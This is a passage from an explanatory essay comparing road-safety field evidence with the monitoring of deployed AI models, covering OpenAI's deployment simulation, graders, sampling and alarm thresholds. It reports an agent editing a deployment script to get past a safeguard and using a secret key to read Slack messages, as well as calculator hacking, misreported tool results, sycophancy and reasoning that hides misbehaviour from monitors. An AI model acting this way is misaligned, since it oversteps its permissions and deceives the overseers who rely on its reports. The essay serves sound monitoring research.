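If the researchers had counted every incident that Waymo reported, Waymo would have looked about 75% worse than human drivers, with around 350 driverless incidents, or 7 per million miles. They counted only the incidents that seemed worth reporting to the police, which were fewer than one in five. The favourable result therefore depends on a subjective judgement about several hundred short accounts, though the researchers would have to be very far wrong to reverse it.

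The same study found 50 reportable crashes involving cars run by Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, and 10 involving cars run by Zoox, another robotaxi company. Neither company had published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and no national rule required them to. Cruise's cars may have been more dangerous than Zoox's, or they may have driven more than five times as far.

Even when somebody reports a crash, the record may leave out the cause. In *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports*, Cox, Teoh and MacInnis (2026) used the date, time and place of each crash to match nearly 17,000 police reports from four states with data from phone apps that record how people drive. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) says that phone use before a crash was at least seven times as common in the app data as in the police reports.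 A safety campaign based on the police figures would have given phones far too little attention.

### Differences between the people in the data

Cars with better safety ratings may attract more careful owners. Schumacher and colleagues found that people in cars with worse ratings were less likely to wear seat belts. More of them would die even if their cars were just as strong, so simply comparing deaths would make the cars look more dangerous than they are. The researchers first estimated that the tests had saved 52,937 lives. When they calculated the effect separately for people with and without belts, the estimate fell by 9%, to 48,352. Part of the drop may have come from excluding deaths in which belt use was unknown.

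That correction was possible because police record belt use, but they seldom know how fast someone usually drives or how often that person looks at a phone. PARTS could adjust for more, including the driver's age, alcohol and the age of the car. In its study, AEB appears to prevent 58% of crashes with the vehicle ahead before these adjustments and 49% after them. The unadjusted figure therefore includes some of the benefit of other advantages of newer cars and their drivers.

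Volunteers create a similar problem. The drivers in Cox and colleagues' study had chosen to install a safe-driving app and may use their phones less than other drivers do, so the app data could underestimate how common phone use is among all drivers. This bias does not explain the sevenfold undercount, because the police and the app recorded the same crashes.

A small change in who volunteers for a naturalistic driving study could alter the results considerably. The 100-Car study reported 195 crashes and near-crashes per million miles for safe drivers and 1,438 for unsafe ones. If unsafe drivers covered 20% of the miles on ordinary roads but only 10% in a study of volunteers, the study would record about 319 events per million miles when the true rate was 444. Researchers can avoid much of this error by comparing a driver's behaviour before a crash with the same driver's behaviour at other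 times, but this still cannot show how people who would never volunteer behave.

### Too few crashes and long delays

PARTS had data on 98 million vehicles, but its estimates for fatal crashes alone were unstable, so it combined them with crashes that caused serious injuries. There is much less data on driverless cars. Carrier Management reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. One or two crashes more or fewer could have changed the Austin result, so it is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are worse there.

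Large studies can also produce different results. IIHS's 2022 study found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but PARTS found a reduction of 8.5%, with a range of 3.6 to 13.2% after allowing for chance. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, and covered many more car models, which may explain some of the gap. The PARTS data showed no clear difference between day and night, but may have included too few cases to detect one. IIHS's night tests on the track remain better evidence that darkness makes the systems fail.

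Field evidence can arrive too late to inform the decisions it bears on. IIHS published its 12% result in March 2023, almost 11 years after it introduced the small overlap test. Only about 10% of the first vehicles it tested had earned a good rating, but by 2023 virtually every new one did. The crash records confirmed that carmakers had been right to strengthen their cars, but came too late to guide the first redesigns. Software changes much faster than car bodies, so field data can be out of date by the time it is published. The Waymo study came out in July 2026, but its data ended in December 2024, before the versions that passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes.

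### What AI logs leave out

AI developers can count conversations more easily than carmakers can count miles, but they cannot examine every conversation. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They collected experts' accounts of what monitoring misses but did not measure how much it misses, so their report is good evidence that these gaps exist but weak evidence of their size.

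Some logs may be unavailable because they contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, or because the company has promised business customers not to share them. If those customers use a model differently from other users, the failure rate in the remaining logs will differ from the overall rate. Suppose a developer can examine only 70% of conversations and finds 10 failures per 100,000, while the other 30% contain 40 per 100,000. The true rate is 19 per 100,000, almost twice what the developer sees. Examining ten times as many of the permitted conversations would make the estimate of 10 more precise but would not correct this error.

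The developer may have no logs when another company runs the model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not know how people use such a model unless the company running it monitors use and shares the information. Someone who downloads a model can also alter it. The remaining evidence is mostly public incident reports, and workshop participants complained that these depend heavily on news coverage. As with Cruise, nobody can calculate an incident rate from these reports without a record of use.

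Harm that happens after the conversation is even harder to see. When ChatGPT told a user that it was proud of them for stopping their medication, the log could show the reply but not whether the person became ill. A grader can label the reply as dangerous, which is a useful stand-in for harm, but people ignore some dangerous advice and may be badly harmed by advice that looks ordinary. Cox and colleagues could match two records of the same crash by its time and place. Researchers studying chatbots would have to match conversations with medical records, which are much more sensitive, and an illness may begin weeks later with nothing to connect it to a chatbot.

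Other failures leave a record that looks normal. An agent may say that it ran a test when it did not, and a grader who sees only its final message has no reason to doubt it. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour among the things that current monitoring struggles to identify. They also describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This was one exercise with a few teams, but it shows an advantage of controlled tests. The organisers knew the right answer, so they could tell which teams had missed it, whereas nobody knows how many deceptive replies in ordinary logs have passed as honest.

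### Failures too severe to wait for

Field evidence can depend on people being hurt. The PARTS estimate for the worst crashes used 5,744 collisions in which somebody died or was seriously injured. Most of these would have happened whether or not anyone studied them, so learning from them did no further harm. That reasoning does not justify waiting for field evidence on a new hazard that would be intolerable even once. For example, no responsible developer could release an AI model and wait for enough cases to estimate how often it gives people workable instructions for a biological weapon.

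The best argument for controlled tests is that they can study dangerous failures without hurting anyone. A crash dummy can take a blow that would kill a person, and testers can give a model dangerous requests or let it try to attack a sealed copy of a computer network. The model may recognise the test and behave better, but the alternative is to learn from real victims. A severe failure in the field can also end the chance to learn. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash was enough to close Uber's driverless programme and another was enough to close Cruise's. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

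The usual reply is that severe failures seldom come without warning, so a company that watches for minor ones can act in time. Road data give this some support. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, and Takata's first known airbag rupture came ten years before the first rupture among the inflators that aged too quickly. OpenAI's published cases of AI agents misbehaving may be similar warnings, but the record is too short to show how often such minor failures precede severe ones.

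Minor failures can also have different causes from severe ones. PARTS found that AEB prevented 57% of crashes whose worst injury was minor but only 42% of those that killed or seriously injured someone. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed to handle. ABS also reduced crashes overall but did not detectably reduce fatal ones. In both cases, a company that tracked its progress by counting minor failures would have overestimated how much it had reduced severe ones.

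Some AI failures may give no visible warning. A model that hides its misbehaviour well produces logs that look normal until the harm is done, and a person seeking help with a weapon may need only one dangerous answer after a series of ordinary chemistry questions. Developers have good reason to act on any minor failures they see, but they still have to test for severe failures before release, even if they have seen no minor ones.

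## Forecasting field behaviour from recorded use

Records of ordinary use show how an old product failed, and engineers can also use them to test a new one. Before release, they put the new version into the recorded situations and see what it does. This tests it on what people actually do, including things no tester thought of, and nobody gets hurt if it fails.

### Replaying recorded driving

One way to forecast how driving software will behave on the road is to rebuild real crashes in simulation and replace one of the drivers with the software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this with 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided every one. In another 39, it replaced the driver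 who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind and the outcome did not change.

The result of 52 out of 52 is less impressive than it sounds, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not initiate most of the crashes that people do. The study also could not reveal mistakes specific to the software, such as those Waymo's cars made around school buses, because it used only crashes that had happened to human drivers.

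Silent running, often called shadow mode, can reveal some failures that controlled evaluations miss. The new software receives the sensor data while a person drives and works out what it would do, but does not control the car. Engineers then look at the moments when the software and the driver disagreed. If the driver braked where the software would have kept going, the software may have missed something.

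With both methods, once the new system acts differently, the recording no longer shows what everyone else would have done. Suppose the driver kept going and the software would have braked. The recording shows the car behind following at a steady speed, but not whether its driver would have stopped in time. Engineers can keep the other cars on their recorded paths, which soon becomes unrealistic, or they can simulate how people would react, but then the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. The recording is most reliable just after the two systems start to act differently.

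### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A chatbot's conversations have the same problem, since a different answer would have led the user to write something else. OpenAI's deployment simulation mostly avoids it by stopping after one reply. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample conversation openings. The developer picks messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each, it keeps everything up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
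2. Regenerate the next reply. The unreleased model answers the last message, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Audit for new misbehaviour. An automated search of the new replies looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Freeze the forecasts. The developer fixes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and counts how often it occurs in the simulated replies. That rate is the forecast.
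5. Compare after release. The same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer checks the forecasts against the result.

The third step is meant for problems like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which no release test measured. The fifth step is unusual in AI testing. Later events can show that a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 replies was wrong, but they can hardly disprove a conventional test score, such as 90% on a set of difficult prompts, because the score doesn't predict anything definite about ordinary use.

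The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, including disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, and forms of dishonesty. GPT-5 supplied only the starting point, so the researchers could score forecasts for the other three models.

The sample excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded business accounts, other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to a large part of ChatGPT's use but not all of it.

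### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer about to release a model mainly wants to know whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. These prompts covered only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

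The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to the scoring. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10. It is still fair to count them as misses, because a test that every model passes cannot detect a rise in the real rate, and the rate for extremist content rose in two of the three releases.

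Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, which means that if a behaviour really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15. The worst errors were more than ten times as large. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
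|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
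| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row shows the method's best result. Misreporting of tools roughly tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The bottom rows show three failures, where the simulation predicted that a behaviour would become less common but it became more common.

The researchers had publicly registered their hypotheses in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. The main one was that deployment simulation would predict rates better than simply assuming they would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

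That score measures how surprising the real count is, given the forecast. For rare behaviours, the penalty for forecasting a rate p when the real rate is q is approximately:

q × ln(q ÷ p) − q + p

Common behaviours therefore affect the average most. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 2.5 for invented facts and 3.5 for extremist content, but the penalty for invented facts was about 40 times as large because they are much more common. The simulation scored much worse than the simple guess on invented facts and better by almost as much on misreported tools. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

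Williams and colleagues point out that their method did better where it mattered. It beat the simple guess of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a guess of no change is bound to do well where little changed, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours those are. The better argument is that the simple guess never predicts a change, so a developer who relied on it would have had no reason to expect misreported tool results to triple.

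After GPT-5.4's release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. These were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The forecasts filed before the release had not beaten those from difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did, but the researchers then found an error in how they had calculated the difficult prompts' forecasts. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which they say no longer counts as confirmation. The evidence that the method forecasts rates better than difficult prompts do is therefore still fairly weak.

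### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. For example, if a user asked for the monthly payment on a loan, the model would calculate it with the browser tool and present the answer as if it had found it by searching. The answer may well be right, but the user is misled about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking.

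Nobody had written a test for calculator hacking. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns a single behaviour, which was also the most common misbehaviour in the study. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least 10 times among 700,000 conversations, which would rule out new misbehaviour more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. One success with a common behaviour is weak support for that assumption, and even if it holds, the audit would not detect much rarer failures.

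The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, so a developer who trusted it would have thought the problem solved. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own past conversations with users. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment (the software and tools around the model).

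The replay environment caused most of the large errors. Replaying GPT-5.2's older conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own had changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so in a perfect environment the worst error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since changed this. Calculator hacking may have been affected most because it depends on a browser tool, which a model may use differently if the tool works differently.

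Real conversations with GPT-5.4 include users' reactions to its earlier answers, while the older conversations include reactions to GPT-5.2. Using the older conversations had a modest effect, so replaying recordings and stopping after one reply seems to be a moderate problem for these two models. Early experiments with simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are fairly similar. If a new model flattered people until they began to ask for different things, a replay would miss part of the effect, because the earlier turns would still contain the old model's more balanced answers.

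### Simulating the tools of an agent

The environment is much harder to reproduce for an agent. A programming agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and the same requests return different results. Letting the unreleased model act on the live systems would be more realistic, but the model could then leak data or delete files, which is the harm the test is supposed to predict.

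Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote a response that the real tool might have given. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.4 had originally done the tasks. In the test, GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn of each one, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

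To measure realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half of the time. With no extra help, the simulator fooled it in 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the simulator four things:

- the original record of the task, so that it could repeat the real response when the agent issued the same command
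- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of real commands and responses from other tasks
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

With all four, it fooled the judge in 49.5% of cases. As with recordings, the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. The agent may also misbehave more often in one version than in the other, even if the judge can't tell them apart. In a separate check of this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

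OpenAI has continued to use the method. For GPT-5.5, it published estimates of disallowed content from replayed conversations and cautioned that they reflect one point in time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the tool simulation to a newer model. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the last turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and a monitor graded their actions. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. This 53% drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

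This kind of test can find failures that begin with ordinary requests at work, which a tester writing scenarios about sabotage might never have considered. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again. In another, a user wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

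There are reasons to be careful with the 53%. The simulation was less convincing than in the earlier study, fooling the judge in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. Among tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, so some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see. This is a greater concern for subtle dishonesty than for actions such as deleting data, which appear in the record whatever the model writes. The 53% also compares two simulations, and only Astra's later record in actual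 use can show whether it was a good forecast.

### WildChat and outside evaluators

Researchers outside an AI company cannot replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their chats published. Those people may not be typical users, and many probably left sensitive matters out of chats they knew would be public.

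Williams and colleagues had three newer models each replay the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If a WildChat replay gives 30 cases per 100,000 replies, an average error would put the real rate at about 12 or 73 per 100,000. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

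*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines more closely where WildChat fails, using five OpenAI models. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the models in the original chats had never done it. But for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. An agent that works for hours with dozens of tools faces situations that rarely occur in such conversations.

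Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some of the behaviours are defined by that reasoning. A claim the model believes is false looks exactly like an honest mistake when only the answer is visible. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

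Unlike private conversations, public ones let anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

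This could mean that ordinary chats can be used to predict how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts, in which case neither ranking would be much use for predicting rare and dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour replies from other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that was an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

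For now, an outside evaluator can use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a chatbot's everyday failures are and to look for new ones, but it is weak evidence about agents. Outsiders know the forecasts' error of 2.44 times only because OpenAI compared the forecasts with its private records. The error could be larger or smaller for another company's models, and outsiders cannot find out until that company makes the same comparison.

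## Designing the monitoring of a deployed AI system

A developer can check its forecasts only if it keeps good records of what the released model does, and those records may also reveal failures that nobody forecast. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial audits as ways to measure a model's behaviour. Road researchers had to decide what to record, which clips to watch and what to count, and most of their solutions also apply to AI.

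### What to watch and what to record

Rao and colleagues, whose report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts, divide monitoring into six categories. The examples here are illustrations:

| Category | Question | A failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A programming agent writes worse code after an update |
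| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Replies fail at busy times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | A chatbot flatters its users |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Someone obtains instructions for a weapon |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | A customer uses the model for something its terms forbid |
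| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Thousands of people each suffer a harm too small to notice |

The categories overlap, but using them makes a developer less likely to watch only what is easy to measure. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the published research, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this explanation, since the company tested for ability and safety but not for flattery.

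The 100-Car clips continued for 30 seconds after each trigger, and an AI log also needs to include what happened next. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. Nobody could have been sure this was a mistake until the user ran the macro and complained.

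An agent's log should contain every command and response, because the agent may misreport its actions in its final message. It should also contain any decisions people made during the task. If the log for the Waymo car that passed a school bus in January 2026 had omitted the remote assistant's wrong answer, engineers would have looked for the wrong fault. The log should also include the model version, system prompt and settings, since changes to these caused the decline in Claude Code. Rao and colleagues note that pieces of one record are often spread across many servers, so a shared task number would help an investigator reassemble them.

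Finally, the developer has to count all use, including use in which nothing goes wrong, and for agents it usually needs more than one unit of measurement. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 actions and takes 50 actions per task, so one task in 200 goes wrong. If its successor is equally reliable per action but takes 150 actions per task, one task in 67 will go wrong. A developer that tracked only the failure rate per action would miss that customers were seeing three times as many failures.

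### Why flagged conversations cannot give a rate

Nobody can read every conversation, so Sheahan used a trigger to select which ones to examine, much as the 100-Car team did. AI judges looked for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether the model had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

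The judges found faults that nobody had told them to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and left the user waiting for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same needless question. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests it picks up real patterns.

But a triggered sample cannot show how often a model fails. Say that the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Someone who read only the triggered conversations would report a rate of 2%, when the overall rate is:

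(0.10 × 2%) + (0.90 × 1%) = 1.1%

About 82% of the violations would be in conversations that the trigger did not select. Reading more triggered conversations would give no information about the others. The trigger is also likely to miss failures that please people, such as praise for a bad decision.

Complaints and ratings can reveal a problem but not how often it occurs. A participant in the NIST workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The complaints about Hondas that braked for no reason had the same limitation.

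A developer therefore also needs a random sample, like the baseline clips in SHRP 2. Suppose a trigger picks 10,000 out of a million turns (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply) and reviewers confirm 15 failures. They then read 10,000 random turns from the other 990,000 and find none. By the 3/n rule for clean runs, the failure rate among the 990,000 could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 297 more failures. The total is then between 15 and about 312. Without the random sample, the developer could not estimate an upper limit.

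Random samples also help identify the causes of failures. Suppose 60% of failures come after the twentieth turn of a conversation. If only 20% of randomly chosen turns come that late, the odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 6, which suggests that long conversations make failure more likely. If 60% of the random turns also come that late, the ratio is 1 and there is no sign that length matters.

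### What a grader's flags are worth

Reading a random sample works poorly for rare behaviours, so developers have automated graders label far more turns than people could. Take a behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 turns, or 20 times in a million. A grader that catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns would produce:

True cases flagged: 20 × 0.9 = 18

Harmless turns flagged: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

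Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct, even though the grader wrongly flags only one harmless turn in a thousand. Counting every flag would give a rate of 102 per 100,000 turns, about 50 times the real rate.

Now a second check goes through the flagged turns. It also catches 90% of the true cases, and it wrongly passes 1% of the false ones:

True cases left: 18 × 0.9 ≈ 16

False alarms left: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

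About 62% of the 26 flags that remain after the second check are correct, but the two checks together miss four cases, compared with two for the first check alone. At the 100-Car reviewers' speed of about 50 clips an hour, a person would need 20 hours to review all the flags from the first check and half an hour to review the remaining 26.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both are versions of the same model, the second may make the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly passed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 200 false alarms would remain alongside the 16 true cases, and only about 7% of the flags would be correct. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. For example, the first could read the conversation while the second examines what the agent did to the files.

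A grader can also look much better in a test than it will in use. Sheahan tested graders on a mixture of real conversations and ones written to provoke bad behaviour, with problem cases deliberately overrepresented. More capable graders did better. GPT-5 found more of the problems than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were closer to those of human experts. Such a test is useful for comparing graders, but the share of a grader's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the problem is. If half of the turns in a test were bad, about 99.9% of the flags from the first grader in the example would be correct.

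Human reviewers can measure false alarms fairly easily by reading what the grader flagged, but missed cases are much harder to find. The first grader in the example missed two among almost a million unflagged turns. The practical way to estimate how many cases a grader misses is to test it on cases with known answers. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 84 and 96%. But known cases are mostly ones that somebody noticed, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. In the 100-Car study, for example, a crash detector checked only against police reports could have missed most of the crashes without anyone finding out.

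People also disagree about some cases. Rao and colleagues list the lack of trustworthy labels among the unsolved problems of monitoring, because correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. A developer can at least have two people independently label some of the same turns, and include a few unflagged turns so that reviewers don't assume every turn they see is a failure.

### Layers of checks at OpenAI and in hospitals

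OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of checks for the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity while it works, run first. A model then reviews the work, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond.

Probes suit the first layer because they read internal activity that the model already produces, which takes little extra compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. A probe also uses different evidence from a grader that reads text, so the two may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

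OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current traffic, which could reveal failures unlike the recorded ones. After outside testers found gaps in its internal monitoring in 2026, the company said it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Most organisations that use AI models did not build them and cannot read their internal activity. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals run cheap automated judges often and have people review the flagged cases. They also think some very risky uses will still need a person to oversee each task. The paper reports no results from a hospital that has tried this approach.

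Monitoring also costs money, and participants in the NIST workshops thought some organisations would avoid it for that reason, especially for agents, whose records are long. A developer can save money by running the cheapest check on every turn and the expensive ones only on flagged turns and a small random sample. The sample shows what the cheap check misses.

### How many turns it takes to notice a doubling

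Suppose that an update doubles the rate of the behaviour in the example, from 2 to 4 per 100,000 turns. How soon could the developer notice? If the monitoring normally gives *a* flags per million turns and would give *b* after the doubling, then approximately:

Turns needed, in millions = (2.49 ÷ (2√b − 2√a))²

The 2.49 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a random count varies by about half a unit, however large the count is.

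| What the developer counts | Normal count per million turns | Count after doubling | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every true case, with no mistakes | 20 | 40 | 450,000 |
| Flags from both checks, confirmed by a person | 16 | 32 | 560,000 |
| Flags from both checks | 26 | 42 | 800,000 |
| Flags from the first grader alone | 1,018 | 1,036 | 20 million |

The first grader catches more true cases than the two checks together, but it needs 25 times as many turns to reveal a doubling in true cases, because 18 extra cases are hard to distinguish from random variation in a thousand false alarms. Even 20 million turns would be enough only if the grader's false alarm rate stayed constant. If that rate rose from 0.1% to 0.102%, perhaps because users started asking about a new topic, the extra flags would look like a doubling in true cases.

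These figures also assume that the developer already knows the normal rate very precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from a period before the update and compare it with an equal period afterwards, it needs about 900,000 turns in each, even with perfect detection. People's requests also change over time, which makes the two periods harder to compare. It is better to give the update to a random half of users and compare both halves over the same weeks, much as researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without ABS.

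Failures often come in clusters because someone who gets a bad answer may ask again. If affected users averaged four flagged turns each, 20 flags would represent only five users, and the developer would need about four times as many turns to find 20 affected users. Counting affected users as well as turns would reveal the clustering.

Pooling similar failures can make a pattern visible sooner. In an example from Kellogg and colleagues, a hospital uses one model to write discharge summaries, notes of consultations and instructions for patients. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a trend in one task alone. Looking at the omissions together reveals that the model drops information when its input is too long. Suppose, for illustration, that each task normally has three omissions a month and now has six. For one task, chance alone would produce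 six or more about 8% of the time. For all three tasks combined, where nine omissions are normal, chance would produce 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time. PARTS pooled data from several carmakers for a similar reason.

### Deciding when to act

A developer should decide in advance what result will make it act. Participants in the NIST workshops saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and one said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Without a plan, people who want to keep a product running can keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

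Alarm thresholds should take into account how many behaviours the developer monitors. Suppose it tracks 20 behaviours that each normally occur 10 times a week, and investigates any that occurs at least 16 times in a week. If the frequency of a behaviour doubled, the developer would have an 84% chance of detecting the change within a week. But each behaviour would also reach 16 by chance in about 5% of weeks, so there would be about one false alarm a week, and staff might soon stop taking alarms seriously. A threshold of 22 would produce less than one false alarm a year. The developer would detect only 36% of doublings in the first week, but 83% within four weeks.

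Those figures include only chance variation, but real rates also shift with what people request and with small changes to the product. Thresholds based on chance alone would trigger too many alarms, so a developer should base them on how much each rate has moved in the past. Kellogg and colleagues expect to borrow methods from statistical quality control, which factories use to decide when a machine needs attention.

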